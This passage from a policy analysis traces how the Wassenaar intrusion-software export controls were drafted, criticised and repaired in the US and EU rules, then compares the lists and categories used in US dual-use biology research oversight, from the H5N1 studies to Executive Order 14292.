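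Hot-patching is a stronger case. Some servers have to run day and night, so their administrators repair programs without stopping them. The patching software has to search memory for the faulty part, whose location ASLR is designed to hide, and then insert new instructions there. This meets both B and D, and the people doing it are administrators looking after their own machines.

The second step caught other defensive tools more directly. Antivirus companies run captured malware in sealed environments, exchange messages with it and watch what it does. They design these environments specially to communicate with intrusion software, which is one of the four relationships on the control list. Another is generating intrusion software, which covers automatic exploit generation, where a program searches software for bugs and tries to build a working exploit for each one. These programs help developers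 decide which bugs to fix first, because large programs contain more bugs than anyone has time to repair and a working exploit proves that a bug is dangerous.

The two-step structure therefore exempted malware samples but controlled some of the best tools for studying them. Bratus and colleagues think this was bound to happen, because "generation" and "operation" are names for automation, and software engineering advances mostly by automating manual work. They give the example of system administrators, who once typed every command themselves and whose automated scripts later made cloud computing possible. Security researchers similarly went from writing each exploit by hand to using libraries and then tools that assemble exploits automatically. They ask at what point in such a history some code stops being part of an uncontrolled program and becomes a controlled tool.

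Just Security found the same boundary hard to draw in a single program. A security tester may have a rootkit, software that hides inside an operating system, and a tool that installs it. The installer may be one line of code that installs a particular file. If that file is spyware, it is hard to say whether the line is specially designed for intrusion software or is just an installation command.

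### What the drafters intended

The officials who had negotiated the text told Privacy International that they had never intended to control legitimate security research tools and had tried to avoid doing so. They said that exploits, vulnerability reports and jailbreaking software all fell outside the controls. Privacy International found this believable, partly because Britain was then spending £860 million over five years to build up its cybersecurity industry and had no reason to harm it.

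Anderson similarly concluded from sales brochures and manuals that the control applied to a narrow set of products marketed for intelligence work. FinFisher and Hacking Team sold mostly to governments, at high prices, with training and continuing updates. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their networks and report the weaknesses, could rely on a general exemption for software that anyone can get free or buy without restrictions and that needs little support from the seller. Anderson put Metasploit, a popular penetration-testing tool, under that exemption.

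There is little reason to doubt the drafters' sincerity, but a researcher who wants to know whether an email is legal can't look up what British negotiators intended. Privacy International noted that licensing authorities could exempt security products, that a British exporter could ask for a ruling on a particular item, and that prosecutors could decide not to pursue a case. These protections are reasonable for a company with an export lawyer, but a student with a laptop full of exploits would have to rely on officials to use their discretion sensibly.

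The officials' own account was not quite consistent with the claim about research tools either. King's slides list malware samples and open-source penetration-testing software as not controlled. The slides' two examples of controlled items are a commercial malware toolkit for law enforcement, which was the target from the start, and penetration-testing software "for testing the robustness of asset protection from cyber attacks".

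### Published and private knowledge

Like other Wassenaar controls, this one did not apply to technology or software "in the public domain", meaning anything its owner has made available without restrictions, other than copyright, on passing it further. This exemption is generally sensible, since there is no point in licensing the export of something anyone can download. Basic scientific research was also exempt, but only if it had no specific practical aim, and finding flaws in software usually has one.

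Security researchers who find a serious flaw, though, normally tell the software's maker in private and wait for a repair before publishing, because publishing at once would also inform criminals. Some flaws never become public. Industrial control systems, for example, may run for 20 years, and their owners may have no practical way to repair them, so the owners prefer to keep the flaws secret.

Under the exemption, a researcher who posted a full explanation of a new attack online needed no licence, but one who sent the same explanation privately to a manufacturer in another country might need one. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed this in an online FAQ about its proposed rule, which Bratus quotes at length. The bureau said that disclosing a flaw or handing over the exploit to a foreign company was not controlled, but that accompanying information on how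 to develop the exploit might be controlled if nobody intended to publish it.

Bratus says an exploit alone is often not enough for the company to work with, though the Bureau may have thought it was. Without an explanation of the underlying weakness, engineers tend to write a repair that blocks only the example they received and leaves the weakness in place. The explanation they need to fix it properly would also let them build other attacks, so no rule can permit the knowledge needed for repairs while forbidding the knowledge needed for attacks.

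Other security researchers also commonly worked with unpublished knowledge. Bratus's group at Dartmouth could study equipment for electricity networks only by signing confidentiality agreements with its makers, which took the results out of the public domain. Many of his graduate students were foreign nationals, so discussing the work with them could be a deemed export. Security conferences earn much of their income from paid courses, where a speaker spends several days teaching what a one-hour talk leaves out. The controls exempted the talks because they were public, but usually did not exempt the course materials.

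### The American proposal of May 2015

The United States acted later than the European Union. On 20 May 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security published a draft, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), which copied the Wassenaar definition but went further than the Wassenaar text in several places.

Exporters would have needed a licence for every country except Canada, even to send a controlled tool to their own foreign offices. The draft removed the exemption for mass-market software, on which Anderson's reading of Metasploit depended, and nearly all the other exceptions that American exporters can normally use. Applicants would have had to hand over the source code of the controlled functions on request. The Bureau also said that the control covered penetration-testing products, and that "technology" included proprietary research on vulnerabilities and how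 to exploit them.

It promised to look favourably on exports to American subsidiaries and established business partners in many friendly countries, and on sales to the governments of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. It would judge other applications case by case, taking human rights into account. But it would by default deny a licence for any product that had or supported "rootkit or zero-day exploit capabilities". A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that defenders don't yet know about.

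Both features are common in spyware, which makes the Bureau's choice understandable, but neither is a stable property of a piece of code. Whether an exploit is a zero-day depends on who knows about the flaw, so the same file stops being one when the software's maker learns of it. Bratus points out that every academic result worth publishing is a zero-day in the sense of being new. Antivirus products have to intercept and inspect what passes through the operating system, and some, including Kaspersky's, have used rootkit techniques to do it. Bratus writes that a rootkit technique in a security product is likely to be structurally indistinguishable from one in malware.

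The Bureau replied that zero-day exploits themselves would stay uncontrolled. The policy would cover only systems that delivered or commanded them, because the Bureau could presume such systems to be "offensive by design". But penetration testers also need tools that deliver new exploits, so that they can try the latest attacks on their clients before criminals do.

To its credit, the Bureau published the rule as a draft, admitted it did not know what the effects would be, and asked companies whether the rule would harm legitimate research. It expected to issue broad licences to make up for the missing exceptions. It also said it knew of no defensive products that the rule would cover, apart from penetration-testing tools.

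### The response

Many people wrote in to correct that impression before the comment period closed on 20 July. Google (2015) called the rules "dangerously broad and vague" and said it would need thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands. It had staff in many countries, and the control could apply to their emails about vulnerabilities, their bug-tracking systems and even some in-person conversations. The Bureau estimated that its standard application took 58 minutes to complete. At that rate, 10,000 applications would take about 9,700 hours, or five people working full time for a year.

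The wait for a licence would probably have mattered more than the paperwork. Iván Arce, a co-founder of the company that makes the penetration-testing tool CORE Impact, described a typical case to Bratus. A flaw becomes known, and an administrator at the foreign subsidiary of an American company wants to check 3,000 devices for it. Headquarters already owns a suitable tool but would have to apply for a licence to send it over. Arce thought the licence could take from days to several weeks, and attackers would be using the flaw in the meantime.

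The campaign group EFF (2015) read the draft as controlling exploits themselves, but the Bureau denied this and the two-step structure does not support that reading. EFF more fairly pointed out that the British rules did not restrict jailbreaking or vulnerability reports, while the American draft ignored exemptions in the Wassenaar agreement. Anderson and the human rights groups supported the 2013 amendment but also objected to the draft. They asked the Bureau to restore the mass-market exemption and to limit the control on technology to transfers to government users or for military or police purposes.

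Better drafting by the United States could therefore have avoided some of the damage, but the 2013 text would still have been hard to apply. By the summer of 2015, people who had studied the text closely disagreed about basic examples.

| Item | Bratus and colleagues | Anderson's guide | Officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antivirus programs and firewalls | Control reaches some of them | Not intrusion software | Antivirus programs are outside the definition (US) |
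| Penetration-testing tools | Controlled | Metasploit is exempt as generally available | Controlled, unless open source (UK, 2017) |
| Jailbreaking tools | Covered | Exempt as generally available | Some commercial tools might be controlled (US) |
| Unpublished research on exploits | Controlled | Not covered | Controlled if it is needed to develop an exploit (US) |

Only some of the differences come from the American changes. The Bureau said that the definition explicitly excluded antivirus programs, but the list of exclusions doesn't mention them. They appear only among the monitoring tools that intrusion software evades.

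### Techniques and their uses

The underlying fault was that the drafters, worried about companies that help governments spy on dissidents, described the techniques those companies use. Defenders use the same techniques, often because they are studying or imitating attackers. Bratus, Capelis and colleagues call this fault "equating techniques embodied in software with just one of its potential uses". Describing the techniques more precisely would not have solved the problem, because a more exact account of how spyware takes over a program would also describe a penetration test more exactly.

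FinFisher differed from a defender's tools in other ways. Its makers sold it to police and intelligence agencies and supported it after the sale, and it ran on people's devices without their consent. Anderson and the human rights groups used the first difference in their submission to ask for limits based on the customer. Anderson adds in his own guide that spyware companies are well placed to know their customers because the products depend on continuing updates.

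Bratus, Capelis and colleagues used the third difference. They proposed controlling "exfiltration software" instead of "intrusion software", and defined it as software that sends data out of a computer without informed permission from the person who created the data or from a user or administrator of the machine. They reasoned that spying requires getting the data out, so this rule would cover FinFisher but not debuggers, hot-patching, or phone apps that ask before sharing a location.

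The proposal is a clear improvement because it puts permission into the definition, but it recognises only permission given through an interface that explains what the software will send and to whom. A penetration tester who copies a file out of a client's network to prove it can be done normally has permission in a signed contract. The software shows no consent screen and behaves as it would if the tester were stealing the file, so the wording could still cover it.

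The Bureau did not adopt this proposal. It suspended its draft and went back to the other Wassenaar members to renegotiate the text, as Hogan Lovells' *BIS issues significant new export controls on certain cybersecurity items* (2021) recounts.

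## How the intrusion software controls were repaired

The American government first tried to get rid of the intrusion software controls. Its May 2015 draft had drawn almost 300 comments. In March 2016 the Commerce Secretary, Penny Pritzker, told industry groups that the United States would not adopt the controls and would ask the other Wassenaar members to delete them, as Lichtenbaum, Addis and Hindin (2019) recount in *Cyber-Surveillance Export Control Reform in the United States*.

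Deleting the controls required the consent of all 41 members, and more than half of those belonged to the European Union, which already applied the controls. The trade news site SecurityWeek reported that the December 2016 meeting agreed on minor wording changes but rejected the American requests. The Americans tried again the next year and obtained amendments, though not a deletion, in December 2017.

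### The amendments

The most important amendment concerns explanations of how exploits work. Under the 2013 text, a researcher could send a foreign manufacturer an exploit without a licence but might need one to explain it. Since December 2017 the control on technology has not applied to "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for getting it fixed, or analysing it with them, so that they can fix it. Cyber incident response means exchanging the information needed to handle an attack with the people responsible for handling it.

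The same explanation is exempt if it goes to the manufacturer's security team but not if it goes to someone who buys exploits to use them, because neither definition depends on the content of the message. The drafters therefore no longer had to separate what engineers need to know to make repairs from what attackers need to know, which had looked impossible.

The exemption still does not cover some research, such as that of two academics who privately work out a new way of exploiting programs, because they are not responsible for repairing anything. When people raised this with the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), it did not change the definitions. It replied in the Federal Register (2022) that much of what worried them, such as describing attackers' tactics or naming products that contain flaws, had never needed a licence.

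Another amendment narrowed the list of controlled tools. The 2013 wording on operating and communicating with intrusion software had covered the sealed environments where antivirus companies study malware. The new wording covers "command and control" instead. An analyst who lets malware connect to a fake server is communicating with it but not necessarily commanding it, so the case for exempting these environments is much stronger. The Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021) dates this change to 2017, but the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes to 2017 Lists* lists only the new exemptions under these entries. The members may have agreed on the wording a year earlier, among the minor changes that SecurityWeek mentioned.

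The word "generation" stayed in the text, so the control still covers programs that build exploits automatically. Developers can avoid the control by publishing these programs, but companies that sell them can't.

The last amendment exempts software that provides updates. According to Dechert's *Export Controls* (2017), the updates must operate only with the authorisation of the owner or administrator of the receiving system, and the result must not itself be intrusion software or a controlled tool for handling it. Lichtenbaum and colleagues say the exemption was necessary to keep self-updating antivirus programs and general programming environments outside the control. It should also help administrators who use hot-patching tools, if the tools only provide updates.

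This exemption is the part of the Wassenaar text that comes closest to ordinary systems administration. An update program copies software to other machines and starts it there, often without anyone watching, and the drafters decided that the owner's permission made this acceptable. They also relied on the program to check for permission, which is harder with general-purpose tools. The insurance company's engineer might copy the model with a program that accepts anyone with the right password, including a thief.

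The definition of intrusion software did not change. Hinck (2018), in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, thought the amendments addressed researchers' worries about sharing information but left it unclear how the controls would affect security products that met the definition but were unrelated to disclosing flaws or responding to attacks. Companies such as Symantec had complained about the controls' effect on these products.

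### What the American rule controls

The United States updated its export list to match Wassenaar's in October 2018 but left out the intrusion software controls. BIS adopted them three years later in an interim rule, which took effect in March 2022. BIS received only 12 comments this time and published a final version that May.

BIS requires a licence for systems and software specially designed to generate, deliver, or command and control intrusion software, and for the technology to develop it. Exploits and anything published remain uncontrolled. BIS's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) add that running a penetration-testing tool from a server in the United States is not an export, even if the client is abroad. Taking the tool on a laptop to a client usually qualifies for an older exception for tools of the trade.

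In the same document, BIS classifies programs that meet the definition of intrusion software as intrusion software even if they also deliver or command other intrusion software. They are therefore uncontrolled, because the rule covers the tools and not the intrusion software itself. On that reading, a worm that carries everything it needs to spread could be exported without a licence under this rule, but the toolkit its author used to launch it could not. Military hacking software may fall under separate arms regulations. An open-weight model like the one in Palisade's experiments would also fall outside the rule, because nobody specially designed Qwen to break into computers.

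Most exports of controlled items need no application either, because BIS created a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, or ACE. An exporter has to check where the item is going, who will receive it and how they will use it. The May 2022 text was still in force in August 2026, according to *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)* in the eCFR, an online edition of federal regulations.

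The exception never covers Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Syria. For other countries, whether it applies depends on a set of country lists that BIS calls Group D. BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* names 47 countries and territories in this group, including China, Russia and Saudi Arabia, because of concerns about national security or about nuclear, chemical, biological or missile programmes, or because of an American arms embargo.

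Government bodies in Group D countries generally cannot receive controlled tools under the exception. BIS defines government broadly enough to include research institutes, anyone acting on a government's behalf, and electricity or telephone companies in which the state holds at least 25% of the votes. In a few cases, the tools can go to police and national incident response teams in places such as Israel and Taiwan, which are in Group D but friendly with the United States.

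The rules are looser for private recipients, who are eligible everywhere except in the Group D countries that BIS lists for national security reasons or because of an arms embargo. Even in those countries, an exporter can supply banks, insurers, hospitals, subsidiaries of American companies, and anyone who needs the tool to disclose a flaw or respond to an attack.

The last check applies to every recipient. An exporter can't use the exception if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item to affect "the confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of information or computers without permission from their owner, operator or administrator. Copying someone's messages, changing their files and crashing their server would all count.

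### One tool, several customers

Suppose an American company sells a penetration-testing tool that delivers exploits to a network and then controls the machines it gets into. The tool is unpublished and contains no encryption. (Most commercial products do contain some, which usually puts them under older encryption controls with their own exception.) The tool is on the control list, since BIS says that much penetration-testing software is specially designed for these functions.

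A British retailer wants to test its own network. Britain is not in Group D, the retailer is private, and it has permission to attack its own computers, so the American company can send the tool right away without asking anyone. If an email from the retailer mentions getting into a competitor's customer database, the exception no longer applies, even though the tool and the buyer are the same.

Next, a Saudi government agency orders the tool, also to test its own network. Saudi Arabia is in Group D and the buyer is a government body, so the company has to apply for a licence, and officials decide whether the sale is in American interests. The agency's honest intentions may help the application, but the company still has to apply. It could explain a flaw to the agency for repair without a licence, because the exemption for technology applies to governments too.

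| Customer | Intended use | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| British retailer | Testing its own network | No |
| British retailer | Breaking into a competitor's network | Yes |
| Chinese bank, even a state-owned one | Testing its own network | No |
| Chinese retailer | Improving its security in general | Yes |
| Chinese retailer | Responding to an attack on it | No |
| Saudi government agency | Testing its own network | Yes |
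| Anyone in Iran | Anything | Yes |

These answers address several of the complaints from 2015. The administrator in Iván Arce's example could get the tool from headquarters immediately in nearly any country. A university group could discuss unpublished exploit research with a Chinese graduate student who was not working for the Chinese government. It could do so with an Iranian student only if the work qualified as basic research for publication.

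The exception requires exporters to know a lot about the people they deal with. One company told BIS that having to check researchers' government connections before writing to them would discourage cooperation across borders. BIS agreed that exporters would sometimes have to check, but kept the requirement. In an example from its FAQs, a security professional plans to train a partner company's staff in a restricted country, and the partner invites a few government officials. The training then needs a licence because the officials might learn something controlled.

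DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) said the exception depended so much on the facts of each case that it would help with only a narrow subset of exports. BIS, however, forecast that about 1,010 shipments of newly controlled items a year would use the exception and only 50 would need a licence. It expected another 120 licences from categories it already tracked, for a total of 170. Google had predicted that it alone would need thousands under the 2015 draft.

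BIS had to base the forecast on trade figures for the whole telecommunications and computer sector because nobody had recorded exports of these tools. Its cost estimate of $2,520 a year for the whole country is harder to believe. BIS allowed about half an hour for each of the 170 forms, at $30 an hour, and left out the time companies spend working out whether they need a form. DLA Piper's complaint is more convincing as a description of that work than as a prediction of how many exports would qualify.

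### The European regulation

The European Union did not have the argument that the United States had over adopting the Wassenaar controls. Its 2021 Dual-Use Regulation kept the Wassenaar entries and added a control on unlisted cyber-surveillance items. In adding this control, the European Union (2021) was more worried about foreign governments using European technology against their citizens than about harm to its own security.

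The regulation defines cyber-surveillance items as those "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons" by collecting or analysing data from computer and telephone systems. The definition does not require an item to break into those systems. Article 5 requires a licence to export an unlisted item of this kind if it may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, this control applies when the national authority tells an exporter that it needs a licence, or when the exporter learns of the intended misuse through its own checks. In the second case, the exporter must inform the authority.

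Under the American knowledge test, an exporter loses the exception if it has reason to know about misuse, so it can't safely ignore obvious signs. The European test requires an exporter to be "aware", which the October 2024 guidelines interpret as positive knowledge. This gives a careless exporter more room, although exporters are also expected to investigate their customers. But the European test can apply to unlisted products, including ones no official has anticipated, while the American test only removes an exception for items already on the list.

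The definition of a surveillance tool is also hard to apply. Under the guidelines, a product must have been designed mainly for covert surveillance, meaning surveillance that people could not objectively expect. SIPRI points out that facial recognition often uses images from cameras everyone can see. The guidelines say such technology could be covered, but it is hard to see how it would meet both conditions. Companies had asked for worked examples, but the guidelines contain none.

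SIPRI also divides surveillance tools into "single-use" products made for police and intelligence agencies and "truly dual-use" ones such as vulnerability scanners, which companies use to find weaknesses in their own networks and criminals use to find them in other people's. It says the EU's control list contains only the first kind, because governments feared disrupting the trade in security tools. This seems to understate the reach of the intrusion software entries, which BIS reads as covering a good deal of ordinary penetration-testing software, but it describes well what governments have wanted to control.

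### From techniques to customers

The Wassenaar members and BIS repaired the controls by adding exemptions based on who would receive an item, for what purpose and with whose permission. They found no better description of intrusive code, and the definition they kept still covers a hot-patching tool or a harmless demonstration. The European catch-all control starts from the customer's purpose and uses the product's design mainly to limit which companies have to ask. The American rule includes both the customer-based limits that Collin Anderson and the human rights groups wanted in 2015 and the permission-based limit that Bratus and colleagues wanted.

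This approach can work with an over-broad definition as long as there is a transaction to examine. An exporter has a customer with a name and address, usually has a contract that describes the work, and can ask questions before sending anything. Someone who publishes a manual has no such customer, and the controls exempt publication anyway. Most of the knowledge an agent needs to install and start a model is in public manuals, so controls like these would not cover it. They could cover a company's private deployment scripts, but whether they applied would have to depend on who received the scripts.

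Using Group D to choose which customers to restrict also causes errors. Egypt, Bahrain, Turkmenistan and Myanmar, where researchers in 2013 found governments using FinFisher, are all in the group. Ethiopia and the United Arab Emirates are not, though Ethiopia used European spyware against journalists and opposition members abroad, and the Emirates used it against the activist Ahmed Mansoor, according to Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026). BIS based the group on concerns about weapons and national security, so it can leave out a government that cooperates on missile controls but spies on its critics.

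For those two governments, control would have to rely on the check on unauthorised use, which is strict if read literally. Police who read the messages on a suspect's phone with a judge's approval still don't have the suspect's authorisation. A spyware company that knows how its product works would therefore need a licence to sell it to any foreign police force, including Britain's. A seller of penetration-testing tools is in a different position, because a government customer can plausibly say it wants to test its own network.

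### Whether the repairs worked

The repairs seem to have worked for people who defend computers. Comments fell from almost 300 to 12, which is weak evidence by itself because people may have grown tired of the subject, but most of the reasons for the original protest were gone. Researchers can explain flaws privately, and companies can send tools to their own offices. Rob Joyce, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, and Congressman Jim Langevin, who had criticised the earlier controls, both praised the 2017 changes.

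The effect on the spyware trade is much harder to judge. The best figures come from the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). In 2024, EU countries received 320 applications to export cyber-surveillance items, issued 293 authorisations and refused 13. In 2023 they issued 330 and refused 20. Authorities approved about 96% of the applications they decided in 2024, up from 94% in 2023.

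Most of the 320 applications had little to do with intrusion software. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, an Italian business newspaper, 233 were for telecommunications interception systems, with communications monitoring software a distant second. That leaves at most 87 applications connected with intrusion software across the EU in a year. This is reassuring for security companies because, whatever other burdens the controls impose, they have not produced the flood of paperwork that people feared in 2015.

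A low refusal rate can mean that officials approve nearly anything, or that companies don't seek approval for sales they expect officials to refuse. The totals don't show which explanation applies, and they leave out companies that never apply. Human Rights Watch sought more detail by sending freedom of information requests to all 27 EU countries. It found that member states routinely licensed surveillance exports to governments with well-documented records of abuse, and highlighted exports from Bulgaria to Azerbaijan and from Poland to Rwanda.

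These cases are strong evidence that asking about the customer is not enough. The exporting countries knew where the technology was going, but they were required only to consider human rights, and a government can do that and still approve the sale. Human Rights Watch wants authorities to withhold licences when they find warning signs. It also criticises the Commission's January 2024 reporting guidelines, which leave so much out of the published figures that outsiders can't tell whether the system is meeting its aims.

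The additional European control has done little so far. In October 2024 SIPRI described its use as limited, probably because exporters did not understand how to apply it. EU countries reported 270 infringements of their dual-use export rules in 2024, up from 192 the year before, and imposed 144 penalties, but these totals cover everything from machine tools to nuclear equipment, so they don't show how often the control was enforced. The best-known prosecution is for complicity in torture rather than for breaking export rules. In 2021 a Paris court indicted four executives of the French company Amesys, later called Nexa Technologies, over surveillance technology used in Libya and Egypt. They deny the charges, and the cases were still going on in 2026.

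Governments have also started acting against named companies. In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus spyware, on its Entity List, which restricts the company's access to American technology. In March 2024 the US Treasury sanctioned people and companies connected with Intellexa, which sells the rival spyware Predator. Britain and France began the Pall Mall Process, a series of international talks on commercial hacking tools, in February 2024, and participating states agreed on a voluntary code of practice in April 2025.

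Blacklists and sanctions don't require a definition of intrusion software, since officials only have to identify a company and what it did. They can also reach companies in countries outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, such as Israel. Israel copies the Wassenaar lists into its own law but, as Hinck notes, eased its licensing requirements in 2016. However, blacklists and sanctions usually come after the abuse, and the people behind a blacklisted company can start another one.

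Defenders of the repaired controls can say that a licence requirement makes spyware companies identify their customers to an official, and that each of the 13 refusals in 2024 may have prevented a sale. Human Rights Watch could also request the licence records. Critics can reply that the controls became harmless because most of what they once covered was removed, and that spyware companies now export under licence. Ruohonen and Kimppa describe a similar history with encryption, where governments kept adding exceptions in the late 1990s until little of the original control remained.

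The evidence supports the defenders on security research and the critics on spyware. The amendments removed most of the burden on legitimate work, but they did nothing to make a government refuse a profitable sale to a friendly state. Nobody can know how much spyware European companies would have sold without the controls, so the controls may have prevented more sales than the 13 refusals suggest. But the exports to Azerbaijan and Rwanda make it hard to believe they prevented most of them.

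## How biology's dual-use policies drew their lines

A virologist and the Dutch government disagreed about export licences shortly before the Wassenaar members defined intrusion software. In 2011 Ron Fouchier, of the Erasmus Medical Centre in Rotterdam, announced that he had altered H5N1 bird flu so it could spread between mammals. He wanted to publish the details in *Science*, an American journal, but the government told him he needed an export licence to send the manuscript abroad. He applied under protest and received the licence in April 2012.

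H5N1 seldom infects people, but it has often killed those it did infect. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) gives an estimated fatality rate of about 60%, compared with 1.1% for COVID-19 in the United States. Nearly everyone who catches H5N1 gets it from an animal. Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who ran a similar study at the University of Wisconsin, wanted to know whether the virus could change to spread among people. If it could, health agencies could look for those changes in wild viruses and prepare vaccines. Other scientists feared that an altered virus would escape from a laboratory, or that the published methods would help someone make one on purpose.

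The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had paid for both studies. In December 2011 a US government advisory board asked the journals to print the conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. Flu researchers in countries with H5N1 outbreaks had good reasons to want those details, but nobody set up a workable way to decide who could read the full papers. The board dropped its request in March 2012 after seeing revised manuscripts, and both papers had appeared in full by the end of June. Meanwhile, H5N1 researchers had voluntarily paused their experiments until January 2013, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

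The Dutch demand raised the same problem with publication as the intrusion software controls. European export rules exempted basic research and anything already public, but a manuscript isn't public until a journal prints it. Fouchier therefore needed a licence to publish his work, even though it would have been exempt once published. A Dutch court sided with the government in 2013, but an appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether scientists need a licence to submit a paper.

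Fouchier had described his results at a conference before either government stepped in, so both were trying to control knowledge that already existed. The American policies that followed mostly apply earlier, when a scientist requests funding and nobody has done the experiment yet.

### Fifteen agents and seven kinds of experiment

The American government published its first policy on dual use research of concern in March 2012. *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*, a page from ASPR, the health department's emergency preparedness office, gives the official definition, which covers research whose results someone could directly misapply to pose a significant threat to public health, farming, the environment or national security.

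On its own, this would take in a great deal of medicine, since much of what helps doctors understand a disease could also help someone spread it. Officials therefore applied the definition only to projects that passed two tests. The project had to involve one of 15 listed agents and toxins, among them Ebola and highly dangerous strains of bird flu. It also had to belong to one of seven categories of experiment, which scientists could recognise from the result they expected:

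- making the agent more harmful
- weakening immunity to it, or the vaccines against it
- making it resist treatment or escape detection
- making it hardier or easier to spread
- changing which species or tissues it infects
- making a population more susceptible to it
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent

Reviewers then asked whether a project that passed both tests met the full definition. If it did, the scientists and their funder agreed on a plan to reduce the risk, and the work could usually go ahead.

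The 2012 policy required federal agencies to check the research they paid for. A companion policy of September 2014 required universities and other institutions to do the same in their own laboratories as a condition of federal funding. The draft of the 2014 policy drew 38 comments, according to The Scientist's *Dangerous Research Regs Released*. That was far fewer than the American draft on intrusion software drew a year later, probably because fewer people work with pathogens like Ebola than with software exploits.

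The list made the rules easy to follow. A scientist studying salmonella could quickly see that the policy did not apply. The second test excluded most of the projects that did involve listed agents. Officials told reporters in 2014 that they had checked a few hundred projects involving the 15 agents and found a handful that needed special attention, according to the Washington Examiner's *US issues new rules for university germ research*. Some universities still expected a lot more work, because someone had to evaluate each project to determine whether it needed that attention.

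The list made the policy's scope certain, but the policy did not cover anything outside it. The list contained no coronavirus, although SARS had killed hundreds of people in 2003. ASPR acknowledges that research outside the list may also be dual use research of concern, and it lets institutions choose to review such work without federal oversight.

A list of organisms is also an awkward way to control knowledge, because scientists can apply what they learn from one organism to another. In 2001, Australian researchers trying to make mice infertile reported that they had accidentally made a mouse virus far deadlier, even to vaccinated mice. The virus does not infect humans and would not have been on the list, but the result alarmed people because someone might try the same thing with a related virus that infects humans.

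### The pause, and an argument about one experiment

In October 2014, after several unrelated accidents in government laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for some "gain-of-function" research. Biologists use this phrase for any genetic change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability, a definition that covers much of modern biology. The pause applied only to work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. Officials sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about projects they thought it covered, and NIH later made exceptions for ten projects.

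The White House replaced the pause in 2017 with guidance for reviewing research on "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". Only the health department set up a review process in response. The department reported few projects, and the Congressional Research Service notes that it never published its reviewers' assessments or the number of proposals that scientists withdrew after referral. Outsiders could not tell whether the research was rare or the department was overlooking it.

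An NIH-funded study by the EcoHealth Alliance and the Wuhan Institute of Virology became famous after 2020. The researchers had made altered versions of a bat coronavirus and found that they could infect human cells. Critics argued that the 2014 pause should have stopped this work. Defenders replied that the original virus could infect human cells too, so the researchers had not enhanced anything. NIH reportedly concluded that the study met neither the criteria for the pause nor those of the 2017 framework.

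The two sides mostly agreed about what the researchers had done but disagreed about whether the result was an enhancement, and the rule specified no measurement that could settle it. A list avoids this argument because people can agree on whether a tube contains Ebola.

### Two categories in 2024

In May 2024 the White House merged the two sets of rules into one policy with two categories. Category 1, dual use research of concern, still relied on a list, but a longer one that included every agent and toxin on the select agent list, which the government already used to license laboratories. Category 2 had no list and covered experiments that would produce a pathogen with "enhanced pandemic potential", meaning one that had been made more dangerous in the laboratory and was likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and cause serious disease. The category applied "regardless of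 its progenitor agent", so it could cover work that began with a harmless virus.

This combination was sensible because the list handled the routine cases, while the second category could cover a coronavirus that nobody had thought to list. The second category required more judgement, but only about whether an experiment could cause a pandemic, which few plausibly could. The policy would have increased the number of studies needing special review, though it was narrower than a proposal from the year before, according to *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), a *Science* news report republished by the University of Nebraska Medical Center.

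Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard who had long called for stricter rules, gave the policy an A minus and said it was clearer and more specific than what came before (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024, *New York Times*). He was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about the risky projects.

### The order that displaced it

The 2024 policy never took effect. Universities had spent a year preparing for its start on 6 May 2025, but President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 the day before. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), the order required the White House science office to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. Agencies had to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" in certain foreign countries and suspend it in the United States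 until the new policy was ready.

The order defined this research as work that enhances an agent's ability to cause disease or makes it more transmissible. It listed seven outcomes, similar to the seven categories of 2012, and limited the whole definition to research that "could result in significant societal consequences". It did not include a list of agents.

NIH began applying the definition within days. On 7 May it said it would no longer accept applications for such research and asked scientists to check their own work for it. On 18 June it issued a second notice about terminating and suspending projects. According to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of an article in *Science*, NIH suspended 40 projects in 2025 and at least several more later.

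About half of the 40 projects involved tuberculosis. Scientists objected that tuberculosis spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics, so few experts consider it a likely source of a dangerous outbreak. But the order's outcomes include resistance to treatment, and people who develop antibiotics routinely study how bacteria become resistant to them. This may be why NIH flagged so many of these projects. Some of the other suspensions were harder to understand because the researchers were studying the antibodies that the immune system makes against deadly viruses and were not working directly with a pathogen.

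People who wanted stricter rules were unhappy too. The 120-day deadline passed in September 2025 without a new policy. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, reported signs that NIH was still funding risky work on viruses. It quoted Bryce Nickels, a Rutgers University geneticist, who called the delay "very disappointing". Nickels had reviewed drafts of the policy as an NIH contractor until NIH let him go that August.

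Both complaints were reasonable. NIH was using a definition that required judgement in nearly every case, but the government had not yet said who would make the judgement, how, or by when. A researcher whose tuberculosis project NIH had stopped could argue that it was harmless, but no independent body existed to hear the argument. Under the 2012 policy, the same researcher could have pointed out that tuberculosis was not on the list.

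### Seven outcomes without a list

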